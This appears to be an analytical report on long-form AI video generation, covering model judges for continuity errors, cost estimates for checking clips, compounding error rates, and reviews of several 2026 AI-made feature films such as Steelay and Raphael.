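A judge can't find a fault in a frame it never receives. If the software samples one frame every T seconds, a fault lasting d seconds has a chance of d/T of appearing in a sampled frame, or 100% if d is longer than T. Suppose a football disappears for half a second somewhere in a ten-minute video:

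| Sampling rate | Frames in ten minutes | Chance that a sampled frame shows the fault | Cost of reading the frames once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame (24 per second) | 14,400 | 100% | $2.70 |
| 5 per second | 3,000 | 100% | $0.56 |
| 1 per second | 600 | 50% | $0.11 |
| 1 per 7.5-second segment | 80 | 7% | under $0.02 |

The last column assumes 250 tokens per frame and Google's price for Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026, $0.75 per million input tokens. The price doubles on 1 January, but even then a model could read every frame of a ten-minute video for less than $6, so cost is not a good reason to check so few frames.

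A²RD's pass-or-fail judge uses only the opening frame of each segment, as in the last row. The other judge also checks the video itself during production, so it is more likely to find a brief fault.

Tang and colleagues suggest that models miss defects partly because they sample frames sparsely. In one example, two footballs become one and then two again, so a judge has to follow them across several frames. In another, a paddle passes through a boat's hull in a small part of the picture, and the model may lose such details when it compresses each frame into tokens.

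But they gave every model five frames per second, so any fault lasting longer than a fifth of a second should have been in the input. They didn't try other rates, so it is unclear how much a higher one would help. It would probably help with very brief faults but do little for a paddle the model misses in every frame.

### When the judge and the generator are related

A²RD's judge, image model and video model all come from Google. If they were trained on similar data, the judge may miss the generator's typical mistakes. It might also score output in the style of its own company's models too highly, a tendency researchers call self-preference bias.

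Gemini wrote the test stories for Do and colleagues' benchmark, and they had a Claude model from Anthropic check the stories again to avoid self-preference. They didn't do the same with the videos, so they didn't measure how the relationship affects the verdicts.

The VQQA results are somewhat reassuring because they show that a judge can be useful without being related to the generator. Feedback from Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the score of CogVideoX, which isn't a Google model, by 11.6 points, and feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4o raised it by 9.4. The results don't show whether Gemini is too lenient with Veo. Researchers could test that by having judges from two companies check videos from both companies' generators, then comparing the verdicts with defects that people had marked.

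### What a checked ten-minute video costs

A ten-minute video could be made from 80 segments, half of them seven seconds long and half eight, since Google's Omni model only makes clips in whole seconds. The model costs $0.07 per second at 720p, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* lists Nano Banana 2 Lite at $0.034 per image. Do and colleagues estimate that A²RD's additional reasoning, which includes the judging, costs less than $0.50 per segment.

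| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One video per segment | 600 seconds × $0.07 | $42 |
| Six videos per segment | 3,600 seconds × $0.07 | $252 |
| Six pictures per segment | 480 × $0.034 | $16 |
| Judging and other reasoning | 80 × $0.50 | under $40 |

The fully checked version costs up to about $308, seven times as much as generating each segment once. Video accounts for over four-fifths of that. Generating three more candidates for a single segment costs $1.58, three times the segment's total reasoning budget, so a judge that raises many false alarms is expensive even if its verdicts cost almost nothing.

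This estimate combines A²RD's procedure with the prices of other models. A²RD used Veo 3.1 and the full version of Nano Banana 2, and its reasoning estimate is for Gemini 3 Flash. Omni might need more or fewer attempts than Veo. Prices also change quickly. Google Cloud listed the earlier Omni Flash at $0.10 per second, at which the six videos per segment would have cost $360 in total. The price cut saves $108, which is more than twice the reasoning budget.

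Users can save more by drafting at low resolution and upscaling only the clip they choose. But the judge would see less detail, and somebody would have to check the upscaled clip again for faults that weren't visible in the draft.

Checking also takes time. Do and colleagues say A²RD takes up to 7.2 minutes longer per segment than VideoMemory, the simpler system that also stores reference images. Over 80 segments, the delay could reach 9.6 hours, even if the hardware can make all the candidates in a round at once. More processors wouldn't shorten the wait much, because A²RD usually has to finish one segment before it starts the next.

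### Comparing distant scenes

Checking each segment on its own can't reveal that a room in minute two differs from the same room in minute nine. The most thorough approach is to compare every segment with every other. For N segments, this takes

N × (N − 1) / 2

comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 segments and 499,500 for 1,000.

If each comparison uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it would cost about 1.1 cents at the 2026 prices for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table compares this with a system that checks each segment against at most ten earlier ones.

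| Segments | All pairs | Cost | At most ten earlier segments each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3,160 | $36 | 745 | $8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | $5,600 | 9,945 | $112 |

Comparing all pairs of segments is affordable for a ten-minute video, but for 1,000 segments it costs more than ten times the $525 needed to generate them all once. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, the same comparisons would cost about $16,000 at Google Cloud's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

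A²RD therefore retrieves only the earlier scenes that seem relevant. For each new scene, a language model picks up to ten earlier scenes with the same characters, up to ten with the same objects and up to ten in the same place. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the video's length instead of the square of its length.

The language model makes this choice from the script, before any of the video exists, so it can miss an earlier scene in the same room, as BlockVid's search by prompt can. If the image model put a blue vase on the kitchen shelf in the missed scene, and the vase isn't in the script, the judge cannot detect that it is missing later.

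Retrieving the wrong scene can also make a fault look correct. If a window breaks in scene 12 and the software checks scene 30 against a frame from scene 5, an intact window in scene 30 seems right. A²RD's instructions favour recent scenes, which makes this less likely but increases the risk of copying a recent mistake.

Do and colleagues limit the software to 100 scene descriptions at a time. Each description covers 7.5 seconds, so 100 cover twelve and a half minutes. For a feature film, the software would have to search in several stages or rely on a summary, and either could leave out the relevant scene.

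### From one shot to a whole film

Small error rates add up over a long video. Suppose a film has 500 shots and each is 99% likely to be sound. If errors are independent, the chance that every shot is sound is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

and the film will contain five faulty shots on average. Current systems are probably well short of 99%, since A²RD's ten-minute videos had an obvious character error in nearly a tenth of their scenes.

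Now add a judge, and assume that every error it catches leads to a successful repair. The table shows the result for different catch rates:

| Share of errors caught | Faulty shots left, on average | Chance that the whole film is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.7% |
| 32% | 3.4 | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

The second row uses GPT-5.5's result on the human-marked defects. The 80% in the third row is an assumption, separate from A²RD's 80% agreement, which doesn't measure the share of errors caught. A judge that caught 80% of errors would remove four of the five faulty shots, but the film would still be more likely than not to contain an error.

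False alarms matter too. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the good shots, it sends back about 25 of them along with the four bad ones. Each new version could introduce another error, and a repair can also spoil the transition to the next shot.

Real errors are correlated. A wrong reference image affects every shot that uses it, and difficult scenes with crowds or mirrors produce several faults at once. Suppose the 500 shots form 50 scenes of ten, and each scene has a 1% chance of being wrong throughout. The average is still five faulty shots, but they now occur ten in a row, and the chance of a film with no faulty shots rises from 0.7% with independent errors to about 60%.

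Judges also tend to miss the same errors. If two judges each caught 80% of errors and missed the rest independently, only 4% would get past both, and the 500-shot film would have an 82% chance of containing no missed errors. If both missed exactly the same errors, such as a slightly different shirt, the second check would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 37%. Judges from different companies might share fewer blind spots, but they would still depend on the same references. If the heroine's reference picture has a scar on the wrong cheek, both judges will probably pass every shot that copies it.

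## What do finished feature-length AI films show?

Several AI-generated films released in 2026 run for 90 minutes or more, even though the tools used to make them produced clips only a few seconds long. Two Korean productions took 6 and 14 months, and their teams spent much of that time choosing between clips and remaking scenes. A third film, made almost entirely by one person, drew the clearest complaint about faces changing from shot to shot.

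### How 13,000 clips became 90 minutes

*Steelay* is a Korean science-fiction film about a young man who puts on his father's combat suit to fight a rogue robot. It opened in Korean cinemas on 21 October. *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films* (Baek, 2026) reports that the production took six months and cost less than about 1 billion won ($750,000). The film was marketed as 100% AI, but voice actors recorded the dialogue and people made the final cuts. The team used Seedance, Kling, Higgsfield and Google's tools to make it 15 seconds at a time, according to *15초를 90분으로…100% AI 제작 영화 '스틸레이' 공개* (박, 2026), published after the September preview.

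Most of the coverage mentions 13,000 clips, but the reports disagree about what these clips were. Baek describes them as discarded options from which the team picked the best. Cineplay's *Ha Jung-woo, Vice Chair of National AI Strategy Committee, Praises ‘Stilray’* quotes Ham Seul-gi, who runs the co-producer Ainos Studio, as saying at the preview that the team "edited 13,000 pieces of footage". In Money Today's *Made a 90-minute film for less than 10 thousand won* (2026), a machine-translated article whose title garbles the budget, Ham adds that the 13,000 came from tens of thousands of outputs. Ham's account is probably more reliable because it comes from inside the production.

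The 13,000 clips were most likely a shortlist, because they can't all be in the finished film. In 90 minutes, each would be on screen for only 0.4 seconds, or about ten frames. If the film cuts every three seconds on average, it has about 1,800 shots, and the editors would have had around seven clips to choose from for each.

At the maximum length of 15 seconds each, they would add up to 54 hours of footage, 36 times the length of the film. If they averaged five seconds, the total would be 18 hours, or 12 times the length of the film. The full set of outputs was larger, and nobody has published its running time.

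Money Today reports that the studios spent more than 500 million won (about $375,000 at Baek's exchange rate) on AI tokens, at least half the budget. At the earlier estimate of $308 for a fully checked ten-minute video, 90 minutes would cost only about $2,800. Even 50,000 clips of 15 seconds would cost only about $53,000 at the current price of Google's Omni model. The rest of the money may have gone on more expensive models, higher resolutions, still images and upscaling, or the number of attempts may have been higher than Ham's figure. A film budget based on list prices would probably be far too low.

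The film still has visible faults. Money Today's reporter noticed stiff movement, dialogue half a second out of sync with the lips, and picture quality problems on a large cinema screen. Some faces looked like people the reporter had seen before. Baek also found some of the action awkward. Neither mentions a character's identity or a room's layout changing, which is mildly encouraging. The robot battles impressed the reporter most, and a metal suit is easier to keep consistent than a face because it has no expressions.

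### Fourteen months of replacing shots

*Raphael* followed on 25 November. At 138 minutes, it is the longest Korean feature made entirely with generative AI. Its hero, Alexei, is a combat android who begins to have human feelings after he meets a girl and a priest.

Baek (2026), in *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen*, reports that the work took 14 months of editing to keep the characters' appearance consistent and their movements natural, which is about ten minutes of finished film a month. But the directors told 김 (2026), in *끝없이 다시 만들 수 있는 세계에서*, an interview for the Korean film magazine Cine21, that the 14 months covered everything after planning and scriptwriting, including lip-sync and colour correction. Moon Shin-woo, one of the three directors, compared the process to animation. Scenes that had reached the finishing stage often went back into production, and the team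 replaced many shots entirely.

Yang Ik-june, another of the directors, said the team remade shots mainly because the tools kept improving. Early on, they generated the pictures first, then made the sound separately and matched the lips to it. Partway through, a tool came out that could generate both together. Its footage didn't match the tone of what they had already made, so they had to decide which standard the whole film should follow.

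In a production that lasts a year, the model may change several times, and a reference image of Alexei can't guarantee that two models will give him the same skin texture or way of moving. A team can keep using the old tool and accept its weaker acting, or switch and remake earlier scenes. Research on drift hardly addresses such changes, because an experiment normally uses one version of one model. *Steelay*'s director, Seol Woo-in, also said that tool updates and changes in credit policies affected the schedule and budget.

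The work seems to have kept the characters' appearance consistent. In the review *AI movie 'Raphael' impresses visually, lacks fresh plot*, Baek (2026) writes that the film avoids the sudden changes in appearance that are common in AI videos. Baek could still tell that the images were computer-made, and found the story too familiar.

A second critic, 김 (2026), is much harsher. *불완전함은 어떻게 미학이 될 수 있을까* argues that *Raphael* falls far short as a film because people, objects and backgrounds look plausible only until they move, the acting can't compare with that of real performers, and Alexei's sacrifice is clichéd and unconvincing. But 김 doesn't complain that Alexei's face changes. The two reviews are compatible because a character can look the same in every shot and still move unnaturally.

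The subject also helps. Yang told 김 that he had wondered which genre AI could do well, and thought an AI playing an AI would count as method acting. The review partly supports this view, because Alexei's slightly mistimed hesitation feels right for a machine confused by emotion. The same hesitation in the priest would probably have looked like a fault.

Moon said the team started when the tools could not yet manage simple emotional acting or action, and had to give up many of its ideas for the direction and the story. The finished film therefore contains mostly what the models could do, given enough attempts.

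Shorter projects can go much faster. Yeon Sang-ho, who directed *Train to Busan*, made a short four-part series with generative AI in two weeks. He called the quality "surprisingly decent", though he doubts AI will easily replace real actors.

### When one person makes the film

*Odysseus: The Fall* retells the *Odyssey*. GamesRadar+'s *An AI-generated version of The Odyssey will release soon* reported in July that the film was 135 minutes long and that its director, Ash Koosha, had made it with Kling. Twelve people, including Koosha, let the production use their likenesses. The film was still in post-production and could change.

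When the film came out in September, some coverage gave a longer running time. gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026), which summarises a review in The Verge, puts it at two and a half hours, but an Italian review from 20 September still gives 135 minutes. Koosha may have added 15 minutes during the summer, or the longer figure may be rounded up.

Koosha wrote, directed and scored the film, used his own face for Odysseus, and did nearly all of the production himself. According to the gen-ai.news summary, critics found the film hard to sit through, but the summary gives no example of a continuity error. The complaints are about length and general quality, so they are weak evidence about consistency.

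The Italian review, Movieplayer.it's *Film e Intelligenza Artificiale*, finds that the characters' faces are inconsistent from one shot to the next, especially when the camera is far away. It regards the poor film grammar, such as mismatched eyelines across cuts and flat or static framing, as a more serious failing. It also finds the dialogue unconvincing and the film too long.

Only the complaint about faces clearly concerns consistency. Eyelines partly depend on spatial consistency, because two people who face each other in one shot should still do so in the next. But they also depend on planning, and a director can get them wrong with real actors. The dialogue came from a human script, which a better video model would not have improved.

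Faces suffered most in long shots, probably because they cover so few tokens there. If a man fills a quarter of the height of a 720-pixel-high frame, his head is about 24 pixels tall, or one and a half tokens at typical compression. In a close-up, the same head might be 30 tokens tall.

| Film | Length | Labour | Reported changes in appearance | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steelay* | 90 minutes | A team, six months | None specified | Stiff movement, lip-sync, picture quality |
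| *Raphael* | 138 minutes | A team, 14 months | None specified; one critic praises its consistency | Movement, acting, familiar story |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes announced | Almost entirely one person | Faces differ between shots | Eyelines, framing, dialogue, length |

The table suggests that labour matters. *Steelay* and *Odysseus* both used Kling, so access to a particular tool can't explain the whole difference. But the three films had different stories, budgets and reviewers, and their makers may have used different versions of Kling. Critics also watch a film to judge whether it works, and could easily miss a coat that loses a button, so a film may have many continuity errors that its reviews don't mention.

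A filmmaker working alone can still work carefully. Kévin Mendiboure made *Catacombs*, a short set in a ruined Paris, from 3,229 generations in 242 hours, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). If the hours cover the whole job, that is an average of about four and a half minutes per generation, including the time he spent writing prompts, waiting for results, watching them, deciding what to do next and editing the film.

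Even at five seconds each, his generations would add up to about four and a half hours. If *Catacombs* ran for 40 minutes, the longest the Academy Awards allow for a short film, he would have generated nearly seven times as much footage as he used. At 15 seconds each, he would have generated about 20 times as much. Even a short film can therefore take thousands of attempts.

### Settling the look before generating

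Selection is expensive, so some productions decide more in advance to raise the share of usable clips. Neill Blomkamp's *Nightborne* is a 13-minute science-fiction horror film made with Seedance 2.0. Human artists drew the concept art, and Blomkamp paid 32 people for the use of their faces and voices. Movieplayer.it considers the film's world coherent and much prefers it to *Odysseus*, despite some imperfections. The short length helps because the director has about a tenth as much film to check. The genre also helps, since faces that look slightly wrong can add to the horror.

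Reference footage can guide a character's movement as well as appearance. *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* (Chen, 2026) describes how Hwang Se-jun made an animated short about a pianist. The model couldn't get some details of the playing right, so two pianists practised for a week and Hwang filmed them from several angles. He then gave the footage to Seedance 2.5 as a reference. A portrait would have helped the model keep the pianist's appearance consistent, but it couldn't have shown which keys he should press.

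Park Sin-woo, another director at the same screening, had his team build digital sets of places in Seoul before generating his short. These serve the same purpose as the Marble sets. Park estimated that a live-action version would have cost 5 to 10 billion won, at least five times *Steelay*'s budget. Building the sets takes extra work, but it can still be far cheaper than filming.

The Korean horror film *Apartment* goes further and uses real actors. The studio CJ ENM filmed a full cast in front of a green screen in four days, then used Google's Nano Banana and Veo 3 to create nearly everything else on screen. *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026) describes the production on Google Cloud's own site, so it is partly an advertisement. Still, the approach is sensible, because filming actors keeps their faces consistent and provides the acting that 김 found badly lacking in *Raphael*.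 The generated rooms and creatures still have to match from shot to shot.

### Does any product make ten minutes at once?

Higgsfield's ten-minute limit seems to avoid most of this work. Before October, users who wanted more than a minute had to join clips by hand, which often caused visible inconsistencies, according to gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026). The article summarizes an OpenAI announcement and refers to "longer native generation", which would normally mean that a video model makes all ten minutes in one call.

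GPT-6 Astra probably coordinates many separate segments. The same update added GPT-Image-2.5 to control how particular characters and objects look, and a separate image model is especially useful when many segments have to match the same pictures. The article also says the ten minutes came from "a single generation session", which could easily include hundreds of calls to a video model.

None of this settles the question, but a user could test it by trying to replace ten seconds in the middle of a finished video. If the software can regenerate those ten seconds without changing the rest, the video was probably assembled from segments.

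Raising the length limit from one minute to ten mainly automates the joining of clips. Somebody still has to catch continuity errors, such as a scarf that is green in minute two and blue in minute eight, or rely on a model judge that may miss them. The gen-ai.news article gives no measurements of how often such errors occur. *Steelay*'s team, which used Higgsfield when its limit was lower, treated assembling the clips into a story as the hardest part of the job.

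### What a finished film hides

All of these films depend on people choosing what the audience sees. Viewers therefore can't tell from a finished film how often the model fails, because most of its failures were left out.

Suppose a film has 1,800 shots, and the director generates clips for each shot until one is good enough. If a share p of clips is usable and attempts are independent, each shot takes 1/p attempts on average. The table gives the totals for 15-second clips at $0.07 per second, the price of Google's Omni.

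| Usable clips | Average attempts per shot | Clips for the film | Time to watch them once | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3,600 | 15 hours | $3,780 |
| 10% | 10 | 18,000 | 75 hours | $18,900 |
| 5% | 20 | 36,000 | 150 hours | $37,800 |

The three finished films could look equally good, and an audience would see no sign of how many clips were rejected or how long the selection took. In the last case, the model fails 19 times out of 20, but a team could watch every clip once in about four working weeks. Choosing between similar clips and comparing them with earlier scenes would take longer.

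Knowing how many clips a team generated helps, but it doesn't give the failure rate either. If *Steelay*'s 13,000 clips all lasted 15 seconds, less than 3% of that footage is in the film, but not all of the unused footage is necessarily the model's failure. An editor who needs three seconds from a good 15-second clip discards the other twelve. A director may also reject a good clip because the joke isn't funny, the story has changed, or, as with *Raphael*, a better tool has come out.

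Short shots also let an editor cut away before an error appears. If a face starts to change ten seconds into a clip, the editor can use only the first three seconds and take the character's next shot from a new clip. A two-hour film made this way doesn't show whether the model can keep a face consistent for even one minute.

Visible mistakes are just as hard to interpret. The faces in *Odysseus* may change because Kling failed on those shots every time, or because Koosha stopped too early, overlooked the differences or decided that they didn't matter. To separate these explanations, a studio would have to keep every clip it generated, including those for abandoned scenes, and record why it rejected the ones it didn't use. It could then report how many clips it rejected because a person or place had changed, and how many such errors it found only after the shot was in the film.
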